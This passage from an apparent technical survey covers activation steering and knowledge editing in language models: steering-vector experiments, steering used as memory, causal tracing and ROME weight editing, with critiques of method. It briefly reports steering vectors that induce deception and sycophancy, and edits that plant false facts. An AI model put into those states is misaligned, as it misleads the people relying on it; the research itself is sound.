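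$$a' = \alpha\big(a+\gamma(h_l-\mu_l)\big)+(1-\alpha)a = a+\alpha\gamma(h_l-\mu_l)$$

Chang and Yasin present $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ as two separate controls, but the right-hand side depends only on their product, so they act as a single steering strength.

One version of the method uses the same steering strength in all 26 layers. The other, called segmented steering, uses separate strengths for the first nine layers, the next nine and the last eight. For every question, the researchers tried five settings and kept the one with the highest score. The score gave a weight of 0.7 to the overlap between the model's output and the correct answer, and 0.3 to fluency.

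Under strict grading, shared strengths corrected 24 of the 260 answers (9.2%) and segmented steering corrected 34 (13.1%). A more lenient measure takes the average of a word-overlap score and a quality grade, and counts an answer as accurate if that average is 0.6 or more. On this measure, accuracy was 3.5% without steering, 16.2% with shared strengths and 25.4% with segmented steering.

The strict score without steering had to be zero, because the researchers had selected questions the model got wrong, with the same grader and no randomness in the model's output. Any disturbance that changed enough answers might have corrected a few of them, especially with five attempts per question. Testing a random vector with the same five attempts would show how many answers are corrected this way.

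The larger problem is that the method uses the correct answer twice, first in the text used to compute the vectors and again in the score used to choose their strengths. The results therefore show that researchers can inject an answer through the activations, but they don't show that the vectors drew on knowledge already stored in the model.

Two of Chang and Yasin's examples illustrate this. Asked which university gave the artist El Anatsui an honorary doctorate in 2016, the unsteered model made up a list of four British universities and chose the University of London. With segmented steering, it correctly named Harvard. The model may have recalled the fact, or the vectors may simply have made "Harvard" more likely. The other question was in which episode a contestant had entered a television game show. The correct answer was 7, and the steered model wrote "77777". Here the vectors seem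 to have made the token "7" more likely at the expense of a coherent answer.

A control with false answers could separate the two explanations. The researchers could build vectors from an equally plausible but wrong university, such as Oxford, and choose the vectors' strengths by overlap with "Oxford". If the model named Oxford as often as it had named Harvard, the vectors would be supplying the answer. If true answers were much easier to produce than false ones, stored knowledge might be helping. Chang and Yasin report no such control. Turner and colleagues' Eiffel Tower vector, built from a false sentence about Rome, already suggests that a vector can push a model towards a false answer.

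A score of 13.1% is surprisingly low for a method that uses the answer. One reason may be that averaging over a long explanation dilutes the activations from the few tokens that contain the answer. Another may be that activations recorded at those tokens mostly help predict what comes after the answer, whereas the steered model has to produce the answer itself. The low score is therefore weak evidence about how well question-specific vectors could work in general.

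### Adapting to a question without its answer

A vector can also depend on the question without containing its answer. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, did this with a method called SADI, which amplifies part of the model's own activation. SADI first computes the mean difference in activations between paired right and wrong answers across the whole network. It uses this difference only to find where the two differ most, usually in a few attention heads. A mask $M$ marks these places, with a 1 for each selected coordinate and a 0 for every other.

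When a new question $q$ arrives, SADI changes the model's activation $A_q$ to

$$A_q' = A_q+\delta\,(A_q\odot M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\delta$ is the strength. Suppose that the mask is (1, 0, 1) and $\delta$ is 2. A question with the activation (2, 5, −1) gets the shift (4, 0, −2), while a question with the activation (−1, 4, 2) gets (−2, 0, 4). The mask is the same for every question, but the direction of the shift is not.

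Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on COPA (choosing the more plausible cause or effect), StoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a story) and TriviaQA (open trivia questions). "Mean difference" is the fixed vector of Panickssery and colleagues. The row below it is an ablation that adds the mean difference at the heads SADI selected instead of scaling the activation there.

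| Method | COPA | StoryCloze | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70.80 | 65.06 | 41.60 |
| Mean difference | 75.20 | 74.65 | 43.20 |
| Fixed vector at SADI's heads | 71.20 | 69.42 | 41.50 |
| SADI with random heads | 72.40 | 71.87 | 42.90 |
| SADI | 78.80 | 79.75 | 44.00 |

TriviaQA is the most relevant of the three because it tests recall of facts. In the ablation, adapting to each question scored 2.5 points higher on it than using the fixed vector. But that fixed vector did worse than no steering, and SADI beat the ordinary mean difference by only 0.8 points.

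The training pairs for TriviaQA may explain why the fixed vector failed. Wang and colleagues used a blank as the wrong answer, so their mean difference compares having an answer with having none. That difference might help locate heads that handle answers, but there is no obvious reason for it to point from wrong answers to right ones.

SADI's scores may also be too high. For TriviaQA and three other tasks, the reported accuracy is the highest value in a grid of 25 combinations of strength and number of heads. This suggests that the researchers chose the settings using the test questions, although they recommend using validation data. The choice matters because some combinations in the TriviaQA grid had an accuracy of zero.

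Wang and colleagues also tested SADI on MMLU, treating it as a single task instead of 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from 44.90% to 48.23%, with gains in humanities, social sciences, science and technology, and the remaining subjects. The largest gain was in science and technology, from 34.26% to 39.35%. The average gain of 3.3 points is similar to that from Roh and colleagues' subject vectors. The models and test questions differ, so this doesn't show which method is better, but a gain of this size doesn't seem to require a separate vector for each subject.

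### Amplifying is not always correcting

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, narrow the intervention further with a method called AUSteer, which scales at most 100 individual coordinates. For each coordinate, they count how often it is higher for the right example in a pair than for the wrong one, and select the coordinates with the most consistent differences. Counting avoids favouring late layers, where activations are larger. They then scale each selected coordinate $x$:

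$$x'=x+\gamma x$$

Here $\gamma$ is positive if the coordinate is usually higher for right examples and negative if it is usually lower. The more consistent the difference, the larger $|\gamma|$ is.

In Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy on five tasks from 78.21% to 83.96%. Adding the mean difference at the selected coordinates instead of scaling them gave 82.05%, so this fixed shift kept about two-thirds of the gain. Choosing the coordinates at random gave only 79.08%, so finding the right coordinates mattered more than adapting the shift to each input.

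The gain also varied widely across the five tasks, which cover commonsense reasoning and arithmetic. COPA alone accounts for about 70% of the average gain, with accuracy rising from 77.4% to 97.6%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that comes closest of the five to testing factual knowledge, accuracy rose only from 86.64% to 87.25%.

Scaling preserves the sign of each coordinate, which Feng and colleagues count as an advantage, but it can move an activation the wrong way. Suppose a coordinate is typically −1 for right answers and −3 for wrong ones. It is higher for right answers, so $\gamma$ is positive. If the coordinate is −2 for a new question and $\gamma$ is 0.5, scaling changes it to −3, the typical value for a wrong answer. Adding the mean difference of +2 at half strength would move it to −1 instead. SADI has the same weakness, because it always moves the selected coordinates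 away from zero. Both methods can therefore amplify whatever the model has computed for a question, including a mistake.

Other methods learn to adjust the vector or its strength, and *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. TruthFlow generates a steering vector from the context with a flow-based model, which learns to transform one distribution of vectors into another. LITO adapts the steering strength. TruthFlow comes closer than SADI to producing a question-specific vector, because it isn't limited to scaling the activation the model already has.

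Zhan and colleagues' own method keeps mean-difference vectors, whose direction doesn't adapt to the question, but changes which attention heads receive them and how strongly. On truthfulness, this gave an average relative improvement of 20% over an earlier way of choosing heads. Like Feng and colleagues' ablation, the result suggests that a fixed vector can look poor because researchers add it in the wrong place.

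### A few vectors, combined for each task

There is also a middle course between one fixed vector and a new one for every question. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, prepare five reusable vectors for a whole family of tasks and combine them differently for each task:

$$v=\alpha_1v_1+\alpha_2v_2+\cdots+\alpha_5v_5$$

For reasoning tasks, the five vectors represent the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. For safety tasks, they represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. An automatic search chooses the five coefficients for a new task using 12 labelled examples, half of which the model initially gets wrong. The search favours coefficients that raise the probability of the right answer on the examples the model got wrong, and it heavily penalises any that turn a right answer into a wrong one. The combined vector is then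 the same for every question in the task.

Combining trait vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a coding task from 59.1% to 72.3%, compared with 67.0% for the best single trait vector and 60.8% for an ordinary mean difference. The combination used more conscientiousness and less openness. On TruthfulQA, combining vectors raised accuracy from 64.6% to 70.5%, compared with 67.3% for the best single vector. In Mistral 7B, however, a single vector did better than a combination on TruthfulQA, at 56.5% compared with 54.0%.

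The mean difference also had only 12 examples, which put it at a disadvantage. In Braun's experiments, vectors of this kind usually needed about 100 pairs. The mean difference has to estimate thousands of coordinates, whereas Steer2Adapt searches for only five numbers, so Steer2Adapt's advantage may shrink as the number of examples grows.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the vectors made a model worse at ranking grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones. Averaged over nine combined vectors, performance on the target tasks rose by 7.5% and accuracy on the grammar tests fell by 2.37%. For the sycophancy and refusal vectors, grammar accuracy fell by about 4.5%.

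### Comparing the levels on equal terms

None of these experiments compares question-specific vectors with a single vector for the whole subject on the same factual questions. Wang and colleagues' ablation on TriviaQA comes closest, but its fixed vector covers trivia in general, and its adaptive vector uses heads chosen for trivia in general. Other researchers may have made a direct comparison. A fair one would have to meet several conditions.

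Both vectors must be built with the same information about the answer, and a simple way to ensure this is to use no answers at all. Zou and colleagues' contrast vectors would suit this. The researcher could ask each question twice, once with an instruction to answer as an expert and once with an instruction to answer carelessly, and record the difference in the model's activations before it writes anything. The question-specific vector would be the difference for that question, and the domain vector would be the average difference over other questions in the same subject. A still broader vector would average over all subjects, so the three would differ only in the amount of averaging.

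Because averaging also shortens the vectors, the researchers should compare all three at the same level of side effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. They should also test each vector on other questions from the subject. For example, a vector for the question about El Anatsui should not make "Harvard" the answer to questions about other artists. This test would show whether the vector concerns one fact or just promotes one word, even though a system that recomputes its vector for every question would never use it this way.

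The researchers should also build each vector from one wording of a question and test it on other wordings, such as "In 2016, El Anatsui received an honorary doctorate from which university?" Otherwise a question-specific vector might do well only because it fits the original wording.

Researchers have to choose the steering strength using questions outside the test set, and try the same number of settings for every kind of vector. Chang and Yasin choose the strength separately for each test question, which is especially misleading. On a question with four options, a method that tries five strengths and keeps the best could in principle find the right answer every time without any knowledge of the subject.

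A useful test would separate facts the model gets right in at least some wordings of the question from facts it never gets right. A vector built without answers could make recall more reliable for the first group, but would probably help much less with the second. If a vector built from the correct answer worked equally well on both groups, and was no better at producing its answer than a vector built from a false one, it would more likely be injecting the answer than helping the model recall it.

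If the domain vector works better, that would suggest that the differences between the questions' vectors are mostly noise. If the question-specific vector works better, averaging could have removed information about the particular fact or only about how the question is worded. An advantage that remained after the question was reworded would point to the fact.

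## Can a steering vector carry a fact?

Chang and Yasin built a separate vector for each question from its correct answer, but they corrected only 13% of the answers Gemma 2 2B had got wrong. This may be because they averaged over too many tokens, but adding a vector may also be a poor way to give a model a fact, however narrow the vector is.

An assistant that hears "I can't stand jazz" on Monday shouldn't suggest a jazz playlist on Friday. Developers usually save such statements as text and put them back into the prompt. Researchers had already saved an agent's skills as steering vectors, but they had left facts and preferences as text. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether facts and preferences could instead be saved as changes in a model's activations.

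### What averaging removes

Suppose a user says "My dog's name is Pepper". While this sentence is in the prompt, its effect on the activations depends on the question that follows, because attention brings forward different information for each question. Write $\Delta(q)$ for the change that the sentence causes when question $q$ follows it. This change splits into two parts:

$$\Delta(q)=c+r(q)$$

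Here $c$ is the average change over all questions, and $r(q)$ is whatever is particular to question $q$. A stored average keeps $c$ and loses $r(q)$.

For example, suppose one coordinate measures how strongly the model favours the word "Pepper", and another how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No". Telling the model that the user's dog is called Pepper might cause a change of (3, 0) for "What's my dog's name?", (0, 2) for "Is my dog called Pepper?" and (0, −2) for "Is my dog called Max?" The average is (1, 0). Adding it makes "Pepper" a little more likely whatever the user asks, and doesn't help with either yes-or-no question. A statement such as "I'm vegetarian" should lose less in averaging, because it requires a similar change in every answer about food.

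The formula holds for any sentence, so it doesn't prove that steering vectors will fail to carry facts. Jumle predicts that for facts nearly everything useful is in $r(q)$, while for broad preferences a good deal of it is in $c$. Im and Li's proof described the same kind of loss, but the variation there was between the examples used to build a vector, rather than between questions about a single sentence.

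### Saving a sentence as a shift

To save a sentence, Jumle runs the model on an ordinary follow-up, such as "I want to discover some new music", once with the sentence before it and once without. For preferences, the second run usually has the opposite statement before the follow-up. The stored shift is the difference between the two runs' activations, averaged over the follow-up's tokens. Jumle uses three follow-ups for each sentence and records shifts at three layers near the end of the network.

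The system files each shift under a key, which summarises the model's activations when it reads the follow-up without the sentence. The key therefore represents the situation (choosing music) and not the user's statement (disliking jazz). In a later conversation, the system computes the same kind of summary, $k$, from what the user has written so far, and changes the activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha\,g\,Mk$$

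The gate $g$ is 1 if $k$ is similar enough to a stored key and 0 otherwise. The matrix $M$ turns $k$ into a mixture of the three stored shifts. A new question can therefore change only the proportions of the mixture.

Jumle tested the memory on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B, using 41 statements. Twelve were facts, such as the names of pets and relatives. The others were 15 broad leanings, such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget, 8 dislikes, and 6 single choices, such as a favourite genre. Jumle pre-registered six predictions and the rules for judging them before running the main experiments. Four of the six held in both models.

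With the gate and a strength of 2, about 98% of replies to 50 unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to the replies without a memory. When Jumle removed the gate, only 6% of the 2B model's replies and 10% of the 9B model's stayed the same. The failures on facts therefore can't be explained by the memory activating at the wrong time.

### A fact reduced to a word

Some tasks needed a fact without asking for it, such as writing a birthday message to the user's sister. At best, 15% of the 2B model's replies and 12% of the 9B model's were coherent and used the fact correctly. With the original sentence in the prompt, the figures were 96% and 98%.

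Adding the shift more strongly didn't help. At a strength of 2, over 85% of replies from both models mentioned the fact without using it properly, mostly by repeating words in a loop. When asked for the dog's name, the model typically began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". At lower strengths, it usually answered that it didn't know.

The memory didn't improve accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the facts either, at any strength. Without it, both models answered "No" to every question, which was right half the time. With the sentence in the prompt, accuracy reached 94%. At a strength of 2, the memory lowered the 2B model's accuracy by 15 points, so one of the six predictions failed for that model, because Jumle had predicted no change. In the 9B model, the same strength made "Yes" more likely whether or not it was right.

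To find out what the shifts contained, Jumle passed them through the unembedding matrix at every layer. The fact's word ranked among the top ten of about 248,000 tokens only in the last sixth of the network. Halfway through the network, its median rank was around 70,000. Jumle concludes that the memory stores a fact as a word to say. This is weaker evidence than the model's replies, because the unembedding matrix is a poor guide to the middle layers. Nadaf's vectors for plurals also produced nonsense tokens when passed through it, yet they steered the model very well.

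Using late layers may have contributed to the failure, because few layers remain after them to combine the fact with a question. Jumle chose them after a preliminary sweep of layers 4 to 23 in the 2B model, in which only the last five layers had effects specific to a fact. But the sweep was meant to find the best layer for this kind of memory, so it doesn't rule out a different vector that works in an earlier layer.

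### Preferences can come back reversed

Broad leanings carried over only weakly. Jumle scored each coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user and −1 if they went against the user's preference. All other replies scored 0. At a strength of 1, the memory raised the average score by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model, while putting the statement in the prompt raised it by 0.72 and 0.81. At a strength of 2, 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's were incoherent, and the gain was no longer clearly above zero. Jumle's prediction of a gain at both strengths and a clear advantage over every control therefore failed in both models.

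The result depends on who judges the replies. The original judge was Qwen3.5-9B, one of the two models under test, and it was unusually strict about coherence. Jumle later had other models relabel all 34,200 replies. By a majority vote of three judges from other model families, the gains at a strength of 2 were 0.36 and 0.28, and the prediction held in both models. But it failed under each of the three judges alone. Jumle excluded one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, from the conclusions as unreliable because the fact's word did not appear in 48% of the replies that it labelled as using a fact. The planned human check of the labels never took place. The failure on facts is much better supported, because every judge that Jumle considered reliable confirmed it.

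Dislikes gave the strangest results. Jumle built a shift for "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan", and the model recommended less jazz, but it recommended more when Jumle instead subtracted the average for similar statements about rock, pop and other music. Across all the dislikes, subtracting the average lowered the score by 0.38 in the 2B model and 0.37 in the 9B model, while subtracting the opposite statement raised it by 0.23 and 0.25. Subtracting nothing also moved the recommendations the wrong way.

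To see why, suppose that one coordinate represents jazz and another the user's attitude, and that the model represents the topic more strongly than the attitude. "I can't stand jazz" might then be (3, −1), "I'm a huge jazz fan" (3, 1) and "I can't stand rock" (0, −1). Subtracting the jazz fan's statement leaves (0, −2), which represents only dislike. Subtracting the statement about rock leaves (3, 0), which represents only jazz. A mean difference can therefore lose the point of a statement, here the dislike, even when the statement applies to many questions. The evidence comes from only eight dislikes, but the effect was large and had the predicted sign in both models.

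### Dispositions and knowledge

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made a similar distinction, based on a broader test. They built mean-difference vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, added them at layer 15, and compared the results with those from a simple prompt such as "You are Marie Curie". GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the behaviour.

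| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge. They suggest that a "Marie Curie" vector shifts the style of an answer without activating what the model knows about Curie's life.

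The scores only suggest this explanation. The judge rated how well the model played Marie Curie, and nobody checked whether its statements about her were true. Stock characters also did much worse with steering, although talking like a pirate takes little factual knowledge. Bas and Novak count a pirate's vocabulary as knowledge, but a definition that broad could also include personality traits. Some formatting rules also worked worse with steering than with prompting, and writing in capital letters requires no factual knowledge.

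The ranking may also depend on steering strength. In a separate experiment that varied the strength, stock characters reached some of the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures did worst in both comparisons. Across all behaviours, steering cut the average coherence score from about 88 to 49, so some failures may come from general damage to the text. A better test would be to ask the steered model questions with checkable answers, such as where Curie was born, and score the facts separately from the style.

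### Steering the decision to answer

A vector might improve a model's answers to factual questions without containing the facts, by changing how willing the model is to answer. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works. They had each model answer every question six times, once with its most likely answer and five times with random sampling. Their "unknown" vector is the average activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average on questions with at least one. The models answered "I don't know" to most questions in the first group, so the vector largely represents the difference between declining to answer and answering correctly.

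An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the wrong answer came back in at most two of the five samples. It counted as confident if the wrong answer came back in at least four. Adding the vector made the models abstain on 18 to 44 percentage points more of the uncertain errors, but on only 2 to 5 points more of the confident ones. It also made them abstain on 1 to 7 points more of the questions they had answered correctly. A random vector with the same side effect on neutral text raised abstention on uncertain errors by only 1 to 9 points.

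The vector rarely corrected a mistake. The models each had between 33 and 71 errors for which at least one sampled answer was right. Steering corrected 11% of these in Llama and 3% in each of the other two models, while the random vector corrected 6% to 9%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the corrections to small shifts between nearly tied answers, not to retrieval of the facts. That seems right, but a vector towards "unknown" was unlikely to retrieve facts anyway. The experiment shows that one broad vector can change whether a model answers, but it does not show whether another vector could change the model's knowledge.

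*TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses this difference. It keeps each fact as a text note in the prompt and trains two steering vectors for it, one that makes the model use the note and one that makes the model ignore it. The system chooses between them by checking whether the model's internal representation of the question matches the note's subject.

They tested the system on 300 edits from CounterFact, which replaces real facts with false ones, so that the note contradicts what the model learned in training. With the note alone, Qwen3 8B gave the note's answer to 88.2% of reworded questions about its subject. But it also gave that answer to 39.2% of questions about other subjects. The vectors changed these figures to 96.7% and 7.5%.

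Without the note, the vectors produced the new fact 1.7% of the time, no more often than the unmodified model. This fits Jumle's result, which Zhao and Wu cite, but adds little to it because they trained the vectors with the note always in the prompt, so the vectors never had to supply its content.

Their comparison of narrow and broad vectors is more informative. Replacing each note's own pair of vectors with the average over all 300 notes lowered the overall score from 0.919 to 0.909, a difference that was not statistically significant. Text alone scored 0.811. But when the researchers added a general vector for trusting the note without checking the subject, the model misused notes even more often than with text alone. In this system, a broad vector was enough as long as the rule for when to add it depended on the subject.

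### Writing on the subject's own token

Other researchers have made models use new facts by adding a vector, and the main difference is where they put it. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, add it at one layer, to the last token of the name that the fact is about. To make GPT-J treat Anita as a lawyer, they take the model's activations for text describing a lawyer, average them into a vector $h_{\text{attr}}$, and change the activation at "Anita":

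$$h'_{\text{Anita}}=h_{\text{Anita}}+W h_{\text{attr}}+b$$

REMEDI trains the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ on 5,000 examples and then uses them for new facts. It trains them to make the model produce text consistent with the new fact, while changing the model's predictions for the words between the name and that text as little as possible.

In one experiment, GPT-J had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options. Given only a first name, it was right 5% of the time, and adding the vector raised this to 66%. When the prompt also contained a sentence from the person's biography, the model often failed to use it and was right only 55% of the time. Adding that sentence's content to the name as a vector raised this to 71%.

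On CounterFact, REMEDI made the new fact more probable than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% for stating the new fact in the prompt. This is an easier test than Jumle's, because the model doesn't have to use the fact in a coherent reply. REMEDI also left answers about other subjects unchanged, as its design guarantees, because it acts only on the named subject's token.

After the edits, the model's descriptions of the subject were less similar to the original ones (a score of 24.8) than when the new fact was in the prompt (40.5). For example, after an edit that gave the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler a career in opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. This side effect also shows that the vector did more than promote the word "opera", because the model combined the new occupation with its other knowledge. This did not happen with Jumle's memory.

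REMEDI's vector for "is a lawyer" is the same whatever the user asks about Anita, so how does it avoid the fixed-average problem? Attention makes its effect depend on the question. If the vector $v$ is at the subject's token, one attention head passes on roughly

$$a(q)\,U v$$

to the last token. Here $U$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it reads, and $a(q)$ is the attention weight between the two tokens. (The formula ignores any change that $v$ causes in the attention weights.) The weight might be 0.5 when the question is about Anita's job and 0.01 when it is about her shoes. Different heads can also pass on different parts of $v$. Jumle's shift, by contrast, goes into the stream at every token while the gate is open, including the last one. It pushes towards "Pepper" before the model has said the word and keeps pushing afterwards, which may explain the loops.

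Some evidence suggests that models naturally hold facts from training at the subject's token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) summarises earlier work in which attributes of a person or place build up at the last token of its name, and the model then extracts the relevant one at the last token of the prompt. When the relation comes after the name, part of this process can also happen at later tokens. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of the subject in five models. The probes predicted attributes far better than chance in all five, with average scores from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, where 1 would mean always ranking the right answer first.

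Facts from the prompt seem to work differently. In a small follow-up, Jumle gave models the prompt "My dog's name is Rocky. What's my dog's name?" and replaced the activation at one token with its value from a run in which the dog was called Pepper. Replacing it at the name switched the answer completely at all but the last layers. Replacing it at "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer. The models therefore don't normally copy the name onto the word "dog". REMEDI shows that a model can use information at a subject's token when training puts it there in the right form.

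Position may not be the only reason REMEDI works. It also adds its vector in earlier layers than Jumle does, and it trains the vector against the model's output, whereas Jumle's memory involves no training. *SUIT* (2025) describes weight editors that start in a similar way, by optimising a vector at the subject's last token before writing its effect into the weights. To separate the effect of position from that of training, researchers could add REMEDI's vector at every token and, separately, add an untrained average only at the subject's token.

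*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a way to compute such a vector from a relation, like the one between musicians and their instruments. In its example, a model links Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. If the step from musician to instrument is nearly linear, a researcher can work backwards from the change in instrument to find a vector that, when added at the name "Miles Davis", should make the model answer "guitar".

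### Letting the shift depend on the question

Later methods edit facts by shifting the activations in a way that varies with the input, rather than by adding a fixed vector at the subject's token. *SAKE* (2025) learns a map from activations for the old fact to activations for the new one, and applies it only when a detector finds that the question concerns that fact. If the map turns $h$ into $Ah+b$, the shift is $(A-I)h+b$, which differs from question to question. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains input-dependent shifts, and chooses among them by comparing the new question's activation with those of stored questions.

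Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, apply maps like *SAKE*'s across the middle and late layers. Llama 2 7B then gave the new answer for 99% of 120 CounterFact edits and for 91% of reworded questions, and 89% of unrelated facts stayed intact. But on another set of edits, two kinds of question required combining the new fact with another one, and the model succeeded on only 7% of one kind and 25% of the other. So a shift that adapts to a question's wording can still fail when the model has to reason from the fact.

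All these methods supply a new fact, but a vector may also give access to facts that the model already has. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen2.5 7B. They looked for single MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. Then they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activation at "X" to an average over many names, and switched on the neuron for the original name, such as Barack Obama. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so switching it on amounts to adding a fixed vector at one token.

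The right answer was then among the five most likely next tokens for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when the researchers switched on another subject's neuron. They counted only questions the model could answer with the name present, tuned the strength for each subject, and found weaker effects in other models. Since the same vector is used for different questions about Obama, it identifies him, and the rest of the network supplies facts such as his spouse's name. Bas and Novak's failure with public figures therefore doesn't show that steering can't reach biographical knowledge, because their prompts contained no name to attach the vectors to.

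## Where do tracing and weight editing place facts in the network?

If switching on one neuron for Barack Obama lets a model name his wife, the link between them must be somewhere in the model's weights, but steering can't show where. Causal tracing narrows the search to certain layers and token positions, and weight editing then tests whether changing the weights there changes the model's answer.

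### Three runs of one prompt

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT models store facts. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a good model completes with "Seattle".

To trace a fact, researchers run the model three times on a prompt about the Space Needle that should be completed with "Seattle". In the clean run, they process the prompt normally and save the activation at every layer and token. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Space Needle", which obscures the subject of the prompt and makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one activation from the clean run, at a chosen layer and token, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation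 carries much of what the model needs for the answer.

Two differences in probability summarise the runs:

$$\text{TE}=P[o]-P_*[o],\qquad \text{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{(l)}}[o]-P_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, the star marks the corrupted prompt, and $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation at token $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect (TE) is how much the noise lowers the probability of $o$, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one activation raises it again. If "Seattle" had a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% with noise and 35% after restoring one activation, the total effect would be 50 percentage points and the indirect effect 25.

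Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation had a large effect at two sites. The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, and is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there. The early site, a new discovery, is at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Its effect peaked at layer 15 of 48, where restoring one activation raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

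The activation at layer 15 contains everything the layers up to that point have added to the residual stream, so its large effect doesn't mean that layer 15 supplied the fact. To find out which parts supplied it, the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's MLP output had a negligible effect, but restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together at the subject's last token brought back up to 6.6 points. Doing the same with attention brought back only 1.6.

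Another concern is that the early site may only identify the building in the prompt. Because the noise garbled the name, restoring the building's identity would be enough for later layers to look up the city. The researchers tested this by restoring an activation while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, but restoring the higher ones worked nearly as well as before. The MLPs in between must therefore add something the answer depends on, which could be the city itself or a fuller identification of the building, like the neuron for Obama.

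Sometimes the important activations are at an earlier token of the name, not the last one. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, they are at "Windows", and when it places the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, they are at "Mitsubishi". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the word "Madame", so it may have produced the correct answer, France, from the French title without having stored where she died. Tracing a correct answer therefore doesn't always show where a fact is stored.

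The early site also appeared in models from 334 million to 20 billion weights, though the layer where the effect peaked differed between them.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

From these traces, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that each middle-layer MLP takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject to the residual stream. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a new fact into a single weight matrix.

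ROME changes only $W$, the second of the MLP's two matrices. The vector that enters $W$ is the key, $k$, and the vector that comes out is the value, $Wk$. ROME treats the whole matrix as a memory that links keys to values, whereas some researchers look for facts in individual neurons.

Suppose that the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and the columns of $V$ are their values, and that training has made $WK$ as close to $V$ as possible. The edited matrix $W'$ must give the new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise disturb the old links as little as possible:

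$$\min_{W'}\|W'K-V\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k_*=v_*$$

Without the constraint, the best matrix satisfies $WKK^\top=VK^\top$. The constraint adds a term with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$:

$$W'KK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ gives $(W'-W)C=\Lambda k_*^\top$, and therefore

$$W'=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

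Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ gives the remaining unknown:

$$\Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the matrix already gives. They estimate $C$ from the keys that occur when the model processes Wikipedia text, because nobody has a list of the keys a model uses.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they still need $k_*$ and $v_*$. They compute the key $k_*$ by putting short random texts before "Space Needle", recording the vector that enters $W$ at the name's last token, and averaging these vectors. They find the value $v_*$ by using gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals. The method resembles REMEDI, which also works at the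 subject's token, but here the edited weights produce the new value on their own whenever the name appears.

### How an edit leaks to other subjects

For any other key $k$, the edited matrix gives

$$W'k=Wk+\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction determines how much of the Space Needle's change another subject receives. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction equals the cosine between the two keys. A building whose key is at right angles to $k_*$ then receives none of the change, and one whose key has a cosine of 0.2 with $k_*$ receives 20% of it. Whether 20% is enough to make the model place that building in Paris depends on how the later layers respond.

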